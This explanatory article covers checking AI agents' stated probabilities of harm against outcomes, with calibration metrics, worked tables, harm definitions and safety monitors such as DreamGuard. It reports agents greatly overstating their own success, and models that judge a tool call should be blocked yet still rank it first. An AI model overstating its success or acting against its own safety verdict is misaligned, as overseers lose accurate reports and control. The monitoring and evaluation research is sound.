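# Checking an AI Agent's Stated Probability of Harm Against What Happens

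## What it means for a stated probability to be calibrated

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it, chooses actions and other software carries them out. An action might be writing a shell command, sending an email, editing a file or calling a payment service. The environment (a file system, a mail server, a person at the other end) responds, and the model reads the response and chooses another action. One run of this loop, with every action and response in order, is a trajectory. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) formally defines a trajectory as the full record of a process in which, at each step $t$, the agent maps the history so far, $h_t$, to an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation and moves to a new state.

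Before an agent acts, a user or a monitoring program can ask it for the probability that the action will lead to a specified harm, for instance that a clean-up command will delete files somebody still needs. The agent's answer is its stated harm probability. A company could let the agent proceed when this number is below 1%, have a person review actions between 1% and 20%, and refuse the rest. How well these thresholds protect people depends on how often actions at each stated probability lead to harm. A tester can check this by collecting many actions with their stated probabilities and comparing those probabilities with how often harm followed.

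Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the actions to which the agent gives 10%, about 10% should end in the harm, and the same should hold for every other number it gives. With $p$ for the stated probability and $Y$ for the outcome label (1 if the harm follows, 0 if it does not),

$$P(Y=1 \mid p) = p \quad \text{for every value of } p.$$

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. If an agent states a 10% chance that an action will delete files, and the files are deleted, the estimate may still have been right. The only way to check is to see whether about 10% of all the actions given that probability caused harm.

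Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities rank harmful actions above harmless ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn harmful action received a higher probability than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an expected value of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

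An agent can be calibrated without being able to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose 8 in 100 of an agent's actions do harm, and the agent answers 8% every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers don't distinguish the harmful actions from the rest. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), an influential review of how to score probability forecasts, gives a similar example from weather forecasting. A forecast that repeats the historical average for the date is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities are not concentrated. Conversely, an agent that gives 60% to every action that ends in harm and 50% to every action that does not ranks every harmful action above every harmless one. But it is poorly calibrated, and anyone who takes its numbers at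 face value will expect harm from at least half of its actions.

### A small reliability table

In an invented example, an agent gives one of four probabilities of harm to each of 1,000 actions, and someone has established whether the harm followed each action.

| Stated harm probability | Actions | Actions that ended in harm | Observed frequency | Error in the stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
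| 2% | 600 | 18 | 3% | 1 point too low |
| 10% | 250 | 25 | 10% | none |
| 30% | 100 | 20 | 20% | 10 points too high |
| 60% | 50 | 20 | 40% | 20 points too high |

In all, 83 actions ended in harm, so the base rate is 8.3%. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the last column, weighting each row by its share of the actions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\bigr|,$$

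where row $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ actions, $\bar{p}_b$ is the mean stated probability in the row and $\bar{y}_b$ is the observed frequency. Here that is $0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.026$. The agent is 2.6 points off on average, which sounds good mainly because so many of the actions are routine. The AUROC of the same table is 0.76.

Real agents state many different probabilities, so the tester has to group them into bins first. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width, a common choice. The number of bins can change the result considerably. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.079 with 5 bins, 0.211 with 10 and 0.208 with 15 on 257 forecasts about share prices. Binning is a bigger problem for harm probabilities,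 because most of them will be small and can fall into the same bin. Suppose an agent states a 1% probability of harm for 500 actions, of which 9% end in harm, and a 9% probability for another 500, of which 1% do. With ten equal bins, all 1,000 actions land in the lowest one, where the mean stated probability and the observed frequency are both 5%, so the ECE is zero even though the agent rated the more harmful group as safer.

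### Scores that need no bins

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between number and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

If the true chance of harm is $q$ and the agent states $p$, the expected value of one term is $q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$. The first part is noise that no forecaster can remove, and the second is the penalty for stating something other than $q$. The logarithmic score is

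$$\mathrm{LS} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\bigr].$$

The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A single forecast's Brier score is at most 1, but one harm after a stated probability of 0% makes the average logarithmic score infinite.

Both are proper scoring rules. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes, and strictly proper if any other answer gives a worse expected score. The absolute difference $|p - y|$ is not proper. If an agent believes the probability of harm is 10%, its expected loss under this rule is 0.18 for stating 10% and 0.10 for stating 0%, so it does best to call every unlikely harm impossible. Under the Brier score, the expected losses are 0.09 and 0.10, so the agent does better to state 10%. The sign convention varies.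 Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats them as losses to minimise, as the formulas above do.

The invented agent has a Brier score of 0.071 and a logarithmic score of 0.254. Neither number means much alone, so it helps to compare them with the scores of the lazy agent that answers 8.3% every time, which are slightly worse at 0.076 and 0.286. But the lazy agent's ECE is zero, which is better than the invented agent's 0.026, so a test that reported only ECE would rank the lazy agent higher even though its answers give no information. Gneiting and Raftery caution that average scores are directly comparable only on the same set of cases, since some sets are easier to predict than others. Base rates also differ between sets of actions, as much between a test and real use as between two tests.

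Someone with the table could also correct the stated probabilities afterwards by replacing 2% with 3%, 30% with 20% and 60% with 40%. This would reduce the ECE to zero and improve the Brier score to 0.068. The AUROC would stay at 0.76 because the order of the actions would not change. This kind of recalibration is easy, but it requires the outcome labels.

### Predicting success, where a program checks the answer

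Calibration tests work well for the related question of whether the agent will succeed at its task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that need changes across several files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted them. A second agent, running on the same model as the first, estimated the probability of success at different points. Before the work started, it could read the task description and code but not run or change anything. During the work, it saw the partial trajectory at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch and judged whether it solved the problem; in one version, it was told to look for bugs first. The benchmark's tests determined whether each attempt passed or failed.

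The table gives the mean estimates. The figures for the estimate before work and for the bug-hunting version are the true success rate plus the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues report.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before work | At 75% of steps | After, plain review | After, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
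| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

An agent that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success after seeing the finished work, and 99% before. Only one average estimate in the table was too pessimistic, the one Claude Opus 4.5 gave three-quarters of the way through. Its estimates fell about equally in runs that went on to pass and runs that went on to fail, so they were no more informative than its earlier, higher ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates on failed tasks were 70% or higher, and only 11% of the estimates on solved tasks were below 30%.

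Discrimination was weak as well. AUROC ran from 0.53 to 0.64 before the work and from 0.51 to 0.58 in the plain review, so seeing the patch, if anything, made discrimination worse. None of these before-and-after differences is statistically significant for any single model, and the intervals are wide, partly because the 100 tasks include only 22 successes for Gemini. The overconfidence, however, is too large for small samples to explain. The best Brier scores any method reached were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 for the three models. A constant answer at each model's own success rate would have scored better, at about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the estimating agents did not know their success rates, but it shows how poor the estimates were as probabilities.

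Kaddour and colleagues also recalibrated GPT-5.2-Codex's stated probabilities with Platt scaling, a simple method that fits a curve from stated numbers to observed frequencies. This reduced the ECE of the plain review from 0.42 to 0.01. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tests three ways of eliciting confidence and similarly concludes that the numbers are useful for ranking but should not be read as probabilities until they are recalibrated.

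Newer evidence is similar. In *Blind Spots* (October 2026), Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary asked models to estimate their chance of success from the task description alone, then had each model attempt every task 32 times. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, was overconfident by 13 points on one benchmark of command-line tasks and by 15 on a harder one. Two small models were off by 22 to 41 points. Repeated attempts also show how often a model succeeds at a particular task, which a single run cannot. On a task about token authentication, both GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

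Where labels are this plentiful, developers can also train for calibration. Hathidara had a 7-billion-parameter model state its confidence at each step of a text-based household game and rewarded it with a Brier term that compared this confidence with the episode's eventual outcome. This reduced the model's ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12. AUROC can be misleading, however. In a related result on recorded runs in three environments, a predictor that used only how far along the run was and how long the output was reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, matching or beating the trained confidence in two of the three.

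A coding task can have a program that checks for success, but nobody can list in advance every file that somebody will miss or every way a leaked password might cause trouble later. The probability of harm also isn't one minus the probability of success, since an agent can finish its task and cause damage along the way, or fail without hurting anyone. Even success is sometimes a matter of opinion. Zhang and colleagues, working on question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, used another language model to judge success, and it agreed with human experts 90 to 95% of the time on the sample they checked. If the optimism about success carries over to harm, stated probabilities of harm will be too low, but none of these experiments included questions about harm.

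### When the number does not guide the action

A calibrated harm probability prevents harm only if something acts on it. The agent's own inclinations matter a great deal if it is supposed to stop itself, but hardly at all if a separate program reads the probability and stops the action.

Aggarwal's study, a single-author preprint of August 2026, tested twelve frontier models on 40 questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as whether a share will close higher in ten trading days. The model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome is unpredictable. Models answered 6.5% of the time when shown only the question, and 54.0% of the time when also shown a professional-looking panel of market indicators. The stated probabilities changed little, with their mean distance from 50% rising from 4.7 to 7.7 points. In a separate test, models answered 24.5% of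 the time with a sparse display, 37.6% with the full panel of real data, and 36.8% with a full panel on which Aggarwal had invented every number.

There are good reasons to discount this result a little. Three of the twelve models, all from one developer, accounted for the effect in the fabrication test, while four never answered and three nearly always did. Answering "52%" is also not very different from declining, and Aggarwal reports that if only answers at least 15 points away from 50% count, the 54.0% drops to 7.5%. The probabilities were also poor. Their average, 49.1%, was close to the base rate of 50.6%, but when models said 55 to 65%, the event happened 35.3% of the time. So the experiment shows that a model's decision can change while its stated probability stays the same, which an audit of the probabilities alone would miss, but it does not show models ignoring a calibrated probability.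 When the prompt made models classify a question as knowable or not before they acted, they called 90% of the panel questions unknowable and then almost never answered those.

The gap is starker in *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026), which gave three open-weight models scenarios in a simulated workspace where a tool call was technically possible but against the stated policy. Asked for a verdict of ALLOW or BLOCK, the models often chose BLOCK, but when offered the same call among alternatives, they often ranked it first. Both happened in the same case in 16 of 60 held-out cases for Qwen3-32B, 35 of 60 for Mistral-Small-3.2 and all 60 for Gemma3-27B. The ranking compared how probable each candidate call was under the model, and no call ran. The verdicts also had no probabilities attached.

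They then adjusted the models' internal states directly. An adjustment that reliably pushed the verdict towards BLOCK shifted the preference among actions by only 1.0 to 3.6% as much as an adjustment of equal size aimed at the action itself. Inserting a BLOCK verdict into the prompt, however, shifted the preference strongly in all three models. This fits Aggarwal's result with the forced classification, and it suggests that a judgement has more influence once it is written in the model's context than when the model would only state it if asked.

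### Where an outcome label for harm can come from

Without a test suite, a tester can check for harm in four ways. The agent can act in the world, and people can record what happens. The tester can run the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the computer environment, and inspect any damage. A language model can predict the consequences, for example by emulating a tool and writing the response it would have given. Or a human annotator or a model judge can read the trajectory and label it safe or unsafe, though that label is an opinion and may not correspond to anything that happened.

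Calibration is hard to check for two reasons. The first is that serious harm is rare. If it follows one action in 10,000, a tester needs tens of thousands of labelled actions to see a handful of harms. The second is that many risky actions never run, because the agent declines, a filter blocks them or a person says no. Nobody can observe whether these actions would have caused harm, and they tend to be the ones with the highest stated probabilities. If a company had applied a 20% cut-off to the invented agent above, the 150 actions at 30% and 60% would never have run. The record would be missing 40 of the 83 harms and the two largest errors, and the ECE of the remaining actions would be 0.007.

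## What event a harm probability refers to

An agent proposes to delete an old directory without asking its owner, and gives a 1% chance that this will cause harm. Nobody can check that number yet, because several different events could count as the harm. Suppose agents have made 1,000 such deletions and someone has followed up on every one. All 1,000 broke the company's rule against unconfirmed deletion. In 40 cases somebody needed the files. Backups existed for 30 of those, so 10 people lost files for good. A clean-up job would have purged five of those 10 directories the next day anyway, so the agent left only five people worse off.

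| Event that counts as harm | Cases per 1,000 | Frequency | Brier score of an agent that always says 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deletion broke the rule | 1,000 | 100% | 0.980 |
| Somebody needed the files | 40 | 4% | 0.039 |
| Somebody lost needed files for good | 10 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Somebody ended up worse off than if the agent had left the directory alone | 5 | 0.5% | 0.005 |

All four frequencies are correct, and the agent's 1% is between 99 percentage points too low and half a point too high, depending on which definition of harm the tester meant. The Brier score is lowest in the last row, although the agent is calibrated for the row above it. When an event is rare, anyone who states a small probability gets a low Brier score, so an agent looks better the more narrowly the tester defines harm.

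A stated 1% probability of harm is neither true nor false until the question specifies which harm counts and how severe it must be, by when it must happen, what alternative the action is compared with, and what the agent and the people around it do next.

### Which harm, and how severe

Rule violations are the easiest events to record because a program can detect them from a log. A company may have good reasons to track them, but they are a poor measure of damage. In the example, 960 of the 1,000 violations affected nobody.

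Severity also varies within each row. The 40 people who needed their files include some who waited an hour for a backup and perhaps one who lost a year's work. The probability of harm falls as the threshold for severity rises, and an agent can be well calibrated at one threshold and badly calibrated at another. Two annotators could also agree on every fact about a lost file and still disagree about whether the loss meets a threshold. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) measures harm by the gap between the outcome and a default, the level of well-being considered normal for the person. It suggests that people use a lower default when the stakes around them are low, so the same loss looks smaller to them.

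Harm can also depend on more than the action on the screen. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, uses tasks in which the instruction is harmless and every screen is harmless, but the whole sequence is harmful. Writing $I$ for the instruction and $o_1,\dots,o_n$ for the screens,

$$\mathrm{harm}(I)=\text{false},\quad \mathrm{harm}(o_i)=\text{false for every } i,\quad \mathrm{harm}(I,o_1,\dots,o_n)=\text{true}.$$

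An action counts as harmful if a careful human reader would judge that it harms the person it is for. For example, an agent might order a peanut snack for a guest whose peanut allergy was mentioned on an earlier screen. The probability of harm based on the final order page alone can differ a lot from the probability based on the whole history, so the tester has to show the same history to the agent and to whoever labels the outcome.

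### Two definitions of causing harm

The last two rows of the table differ only in the five cases where the clean-up job would have removed the files anyway. Philosophers have long argued about cases like these, and two groups have expressed competing views mathematically.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted view, that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They compare the action $a$ with a default action $\bar a$, which the user of the definition has to name. The harm done by $a$ in situation $x$, once outcome $y$ has followed, is

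$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P\bigl(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y\bigr)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

$U$ is how good an outcome is for the person, and $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that would have followed the default action. The maximum sets harm to zero when the action left her better off, so benefits to some people do not cancel harms to others. If outcomes are either good (1) or bad (0), the expected harm before acting is the probability $P(Y_{\bar a}=1,\,Y_a=0)$ that the default would have turned out well and the action turns out badly. With a finer scale, the formula gives an average amount of loss, which cannot be compared with how often harm occurs.

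Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, but treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived untreated.

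Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm causally. An action harms someone if her outcome is worse than a default utility and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, they change the action and may hold other facts as they actually were. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. By their definition, the heart attack caused his death and harmed him, because he lives if one removes it while holding fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. On the simple counterfactual view, the heart attack did him no harm, because he would have died either way.

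The five disputed directories have the same structure. The clean-up job never removed those files, because the agent had already deleted them. If we hold fixed that the job did not remove them, the files would have survived had the agent left them alone, so the agent's deletion caused the loss. The loss counts as harm if the default is that people have their files, which gives 10 cases per 1,000. If the default takes the clean-up job into account, those five owners had no claim to the files after the next day, and the count is 5 per 1,000.

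Richens and colleagues' definition can also give both numbers. Their formula gives 5, and a variant that ignores any effect the deletion has through the clean-up job gives 10. After picking a definition, the tester still has to choose a default utility in one framework or the causal paths to include in the other, and that choice determines whether 1% or 0.5% is right.

The two groups disagree about other cases. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and triggers a rare allergic reaction has clearly harmed the patient, yet the harm is zero by definition if the guideline treatment is the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that the default should be no treatment, because the question is about the treatment itself. They in turn describe a theft in which a third person repays the victim in full. The victim is then no worse off than the default, so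 there is no harm under the causal definition unless one sets the default implausibly high. Outcome labels can have the same problem, because a label written after somebody has repaired the damage can omit the harm.

### What outcome records can show

Even after choosing the counterfactual definition, a tester cannot determine the frequency of harm from outcome records, because each directory was either deleted or left alone and nobody sees both outcomes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its beliefs, including its beliefs about harm. Even when an agent's beliefs about the effect of every decision are correct, an observer can infer its belief about harm from its behaviour only to within a range.

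Their counterfactual harm gap is the probability defined above, for a decision $d$ and a baseline $d_0$. The limits that they print for it can't be right, however. On the two treatments they would put the harm between 30% and 50%, when the true values are 0% and 10%. The printed expression bounds the chance that a patient recovers under both decisions. For harm itself, the standard limits are

$$\max\{0,\;P(Y_{d_0}=1)-P(Y_d=1)\}\;\le\;P(Y_{d_0}=1,\,Y_d=0)\;\le\;\min\{P(Y_{d_0}=1),\;P(Y_d=0)\}.$$

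These give a range of 0% to 20% for the treatments and 0.5% to 1% for the directories. The true value for the directories is 0.5%, because everyone who would lose files to the clean-up job also loses them to the agent. But a tester who knew only the two loss rates could not rule out 1%.

Bellot and colleagues also define a causal harm gap,

$$P\bigl(Y_{d_1}=\text{harm}\;\big|\;\text{no harm},\,d_0\bigr),$$

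the chance that decision $d_1$ would have produced harm in a case where the agent took the baseline $d_0$ and no harm occurred. For treatment 2, this is 20%, twice the counterfactual gap, because it counts only the patients who survive without treatment. They present it as a version of the causal account and cite Beckers and colleagues as an example of that account, but it has no default utility and does not hold other facts fixed, so it is best treated as a third quantity. It is the natural one for an action that the agent considered and did not take, although estimating it is a problem of its own.

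### Compared with what

The table compared deletion with leaving the directory alone. Other baselines are just as reasonable. Suppose that, without the agent, a nightly script would delete old directories, also without asking, and that an owner, if asked, would always copy out the files she needs.

| Baseline | What would have happened | People worse off a week later, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | The directory stays, unless the clean-up job purges it | 5 |
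| The usual action | The nightly script deletes it | 0 |
| The best available action | The agent asks, and the owner copies what she needs | 10 |

Doing nothing is the simplest baseline, but it can itself be dangerous. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead. The driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, and the crash is eight seconds away, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him mildly. The manufacturer considers only two options, the fence and a worse crash, and concludes that the fence was justified. Bob says he would have avoided both if the car had alerted him. With utilities of 1 for no injury, 0.5 for the fence and 0 for the crash, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives steering into the fence a harm of 0 compared with doing nothing, and 0.5 compared with alerting Bob if he is right about his driving. The dispute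 is about which options were available, which a record of the accident can't settle.

When the baseline for harm is the usual action, an agent that copies a harmful practice counts as harmless by definition. This may still be the right comparison for a company deciding whether to replace its script with an agent, but it is a poor one for the people who lose their files.

If the baseline is the best available action, any failure to help counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues, like Richens and colleagues, discuss someone who decides not to give another person a set of golf clubs, and neither group wants to call that harm. Beckers and colleagues avoid that result with a default utility, and they like that the default can vary. Not tipping a waiter harms him in the United States, where he depends on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Richens and colleagues think this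 isn't enough. In their version, a thief will rob Bob unless he is holding a golf club, and Alice, who knows nothing about the thief, keeps her clubs. If the default is high enough for the robbery to count as harm, then Alice has harmed Bob too. Richens and colleagues also show that in the simplest cases the causal definition amounts to trying every possible baseline, keeping the worst result and adding a cut-off.

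When a program uses the stated probability to decide whether an action goes ahead, the most useful baseline is what happens if the program blocks the action. If a blocked deletion leaves the directory alone, the right frequency is 0.5%, but if the program passes the case to a person who asks the owner, it is 1%.

### By when

On the afternoon of the deletion, before anyone has restored a backup or the clean-up job has run, 40 people per 1,000 lack files that they need and would otherwise have had. A week later, 5 per 1,000 do. The frequency of harm has fallen from 4% to 0.5%, although the definition of harm and the baseline are the same.

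For an agent that takes many steps, the deadline is often a step in the trajectory rather than a date. Let $T$ be the step at which harm first occurs, $t$ the current step and $n$ the last step. A harm probability could be the chance that the current action causes harm, $P(T=t)$; that harm first occurs $k$ steps later, $P(T=t+k)$; or that harm occurs at any point from now until the run ends, $P(t\le T\le n)$.

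*SafetyDrift* (2026) illustrates how much the probability of harm depends on the period it covers. It sorts the states of a run into five risk levels, from safe to violated, and estimates how often agents move between them from 2,375 transitions in 285 recorded runs. A run that reaches the violated level stays there. From the mild level, 13% of next steps lead to a violation. If that risk stayed constant, which it would not in a real run, the chance of a first violation exactly five steps from now would be 7%, and the chance of a violation within eight steps, about the average run length, would be 67%. An agent that answers 13% would therefore be right about the next step but would greatly underestimate the risk over the whole run.

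Hathidara's work on predicting task success, discussed earlier, uses the outcome of the whole run as the target. Long tasks have many valid paths, so it is often unclear whether a single step is correct, but the final result is clear. The drawback is that every step is labeled with the outcome of its run. A ten-step run that ends in harm contributes ten harm labels for one harm, and Hathidara notes that this makes the confidence intervals on recorded runs too narrow.

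### DreamGuard's two scores

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitoring program that separates two time horizons. Before each proposed action runs, a small neural network reads it, updates a compact summary of the trajectory, predicts the state after the action, and computes an immediate-hazard score and a prefix-risk score. The agent doesn't state these scores itself, but the training labels clearly define what each one means.

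The label for the immediate-hazard score is 1 if the proposed action would itself trigger a hazardous outcome, and 0 otherwise. The prefix-risk score is meant to pick up danger that builds over several steps. Its training target is 1 at a hazardous step and fades with distance from the first hazard at step $t^{\mathrm{haz}}$:

$$y^{\mathrm{pre}}_t=\exp\!\left(-\frac{t^{\mathrm{haz}}-t-1}{\rho}\right)\quad\text{for } 1\le t^{\mathrm{haz}}-t\le K,$$

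and 0 for steps further away or in runs without a hazard. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link, where each operation looks routine. The table stretches this to six steps, with $\rho=2$ and $K=4$ chosen for illustration.

| Step | Action | Immediate-hazard label | Prefix-risk target | Harm at any point before the end |
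|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the shared folders | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Search for a report | 0 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 3 | Open the internal file | 0 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 4 | Move it to the workspace | 0 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 5 | Rename it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Create a public link | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At step 3, an agent that foresaw everything would state 0% for a hazard at this step and 100% for harm before the end. Scoring a single number against both labels would penalize this agent whatever number it stated. If the two events have probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, a stated probability $p$ has expected Brier penalties of $(p-q_1)^2$ and $(p-q_2)^2$ above the unavoidable noise, and their sum is smallest when $p$ is midway between $q_1$ and $q_2$. With the 13% and 67% from above, that is 40%, which is calibrated for neither event. Since harm at this step is also harm before the end, one number can be right for both only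 when harm cannot first occur at a later step.

The prefix-risk score also differs from the probability of harm before the end, because it discounts distant hazards. A perfectly trained network would output the average discounted target over similar histories. With the settings in the table, a 20% chance of a hazard three steps ahead and a 7% chance of one right now both give a score of about 0.07. A tester could compare this score with the average of the discounted targets, but not with a plain frequency.

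DreamGuard then smooths the prefix-risk score over the whole run and, separately, over a recent window, and uses a noisy-or to combine both results with the immediate-hazard score. This rule treats the three scores as separate reasons for alarm, so three equally weighted scores of 0.2 would combine to 0.49. But two of the three come from the same prefix-risk numbers, so the total partly counts the same evidence twice. The total works as an alarm level, but it is not the probability of a specific event.

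Lin and colleagues call their thresholds calibrated, but in a different sense. They take the highest combined score from each of a set of safe runs and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of safe runs would exceed it. With 99 safe runs and a 5% target, the threshold is the 95th-lowest of these maxima. This controls false alarms among safe runs but gives little information about how many flagged runs would have ended in harm. On held-out runs from *SafetyDrift*, the program wrongly flagged 3.7% of safe runs and stepped in before the first hazard in 96.3% of unsafe ones. With the same thresholds, it wrongly flagged 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4% of safe runs on three other benchmarks, so even this kind of calibration did not transfer to them.

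Both scores are useful. On one of those benchmarks, removing the immediate-hazard score cut the share of unsafe runs the program caught from 77.2% to 37.5%, and removing the prefix-risk score raised false alarms from 9.8% to 24.9%. An agent could also state two probabilities, each with its own label.

### Under whose continuation

The probability that a deletion causes permanent loss also depends on what people do afterwards. The 1% figure assumes that somebody restores the backup in all 30 cases where one exists. If nobody notices the missing files until the backups expire, 4% of deletions end in permanent loss.

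The agent's own next steps matter in the same way. Suppose that it deletes in two stages, first moving the directory to a trash folder and then emptying the folder. If nobody looks, 1% of the moves end in permanent loss. If a person reviews the emptying step and rescues needed files nine times in ten, 0.1% do. So the harm probability of the move has no value until the question states whether that review will happen:

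$$P(Y=1\mid h_t,\,a_t,\,\text{continuation}).$$

When the stated probability determines whether a person reviews an action, there may be no single number the agent can state that matches how often harm follows. Under the thresholds from the beginning, the agent proceeds below 1%, a person reviews between 1% and 20%, and the company refuses anything higher. If the agent states less than 1% for the move, nobody reviews it, and 1% of such moves end in loss. If it states 1% to 20%, a person reviews the move, and the frequency of loss is 0.1%. If it states more, the move never happens. No single number matches the outcome, however well the agent understands the situation. The agent can avoid this by stating two probabilities, 1% if nobody reviews the emptying step and 0.1% if a person does. The company can apply its thresholds to the first number, and a tester can check the first against unreviewed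 moves and the second against reviewed ones.

Even without a reviewer, the continuation can come from a different agent than the one that states the number. In part of Hathidara's training, the outcome labels came from recorded runs of the untrained model. The model in training wrote confidences at points along these runs but never acted, so it was forecasting what the untrained model would go on to achieve. A harm probability trained this way could be wrong for the trained agent if training had made that agent more or less careful.

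Whether an agent's action leads to harm can also depend on what other people do. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tests language models as simulators in Diplomacy, a board game in which the players' simultaneous moves decide the result. Plans looked more successful in the language model's simulation than when a game engine replayed them. When the model chose among several candidate moves, the gain it predicted grew with the number of candidates, but the gain in the actual game did not. Models also misjudged the effects of moves that nobody had made, though fine-tuned models did so far less when given the other players' moves. If this carries over to harm, an agent's estimate will depend heavily on what it assumes other people will do, so the question asking for the estimate should state that assumption.

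A harm probability still needs a specified event when the action is run in a sandbox. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes the result of one such run as the outcome of a single tested step under the available checks, so the result doesn't cover anything that happens afterwards.

For the directory, a question with all four parts could read: "What is the probability that, seven days after you delete this directory, somebody needs a file from it, cannot recover it, and would have had it if you had not deleted the directory? Assume that people restore backups where they exist and that nobody reviews your later steps." The correct answer is 0.5%.

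## Which group of actions the harm frequency is taken from

The 0.5% came from following up 1,000 deletions, but the agent is about to delete one particular directory, and it can do that only once. That deletion will either cause someone to lose needed files or not, so any frequency other than 0% or 100% has to come from a set that includes other deletions, and the tester has to decide which ones.

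Harm here means that somebody permanently loses files they need, which happened in 10 of the 1,000 deletions. Suppose 900 of the directories had backups, 100 did not, and all 10 losses were among the 100 without backups. The agent sees that an old directory has no backup and states a 5% probability of harm. It turns out that nobody needs anything in the directory.

| Set of actions | Frequency of loss | Error in the stated 5% |
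|---|---|---|
| The same directory in the same state, deleted again and again | 0% | 5 points too high |
| The 100 old directories without a backup, which look alike to the agent | 10% | 5 points too low |
| All 1,000 deletions of old directories | 1% | 4 points too high |
| Every action, of any kind, to which the agent gives 5% | 6% (invented) | 1 point too low |

### One case, many sets

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and John Venn wrote about it in 1866. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes the usual way to estimate the chance that a woman named Alice will die within 12 months, which is to pick a large set of people that includes her and report the share who died. But Alice belongs to many sets, and the share who died differs from one to another.

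An old piece of advice is to use the narrowest set with reliable data. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a case where this advice doesn't settle which set to use. Only 10 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so there are no others to base an estimate on. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% based on all attendees, 10% based on scouts and 33% based on Canadians.

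We can still work out from these counts that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one of them was both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. None of the three frequencies gives this answer, because each is based on only part of what is known.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem also affects people who don't define probability as a frequency, since most other informative theories of probability have their own version of it. He thinks the question of what an event's probability is disappears once we accept that every probability is conditional on something. For example, "the probability that this deletion causes a loss" is incomplete until we add a condition such as "given that there is no backup". Hájek concedes that this leaves the question of which conditional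 probability somebody should rely on, which is the question a tester faces.

### The same state, repeated

If the environment is deterministic and everyone acts the same way after each deletion, repeatedly deleting the same directory from the same state always gives the same result. This shows whether the owner will lose her files, but the harm frequency can only be 0 or 1, so only an agent that knew each outcome in advance could be calibrated against it. Suppose deleting directories without backups causes harm in 10 of 100 cases. An agent that says 10% for each is correct about the group, but compared with each directory's own frequency, it would be off by 10 percentage points in 90 cases and by 90 points in the other 10.

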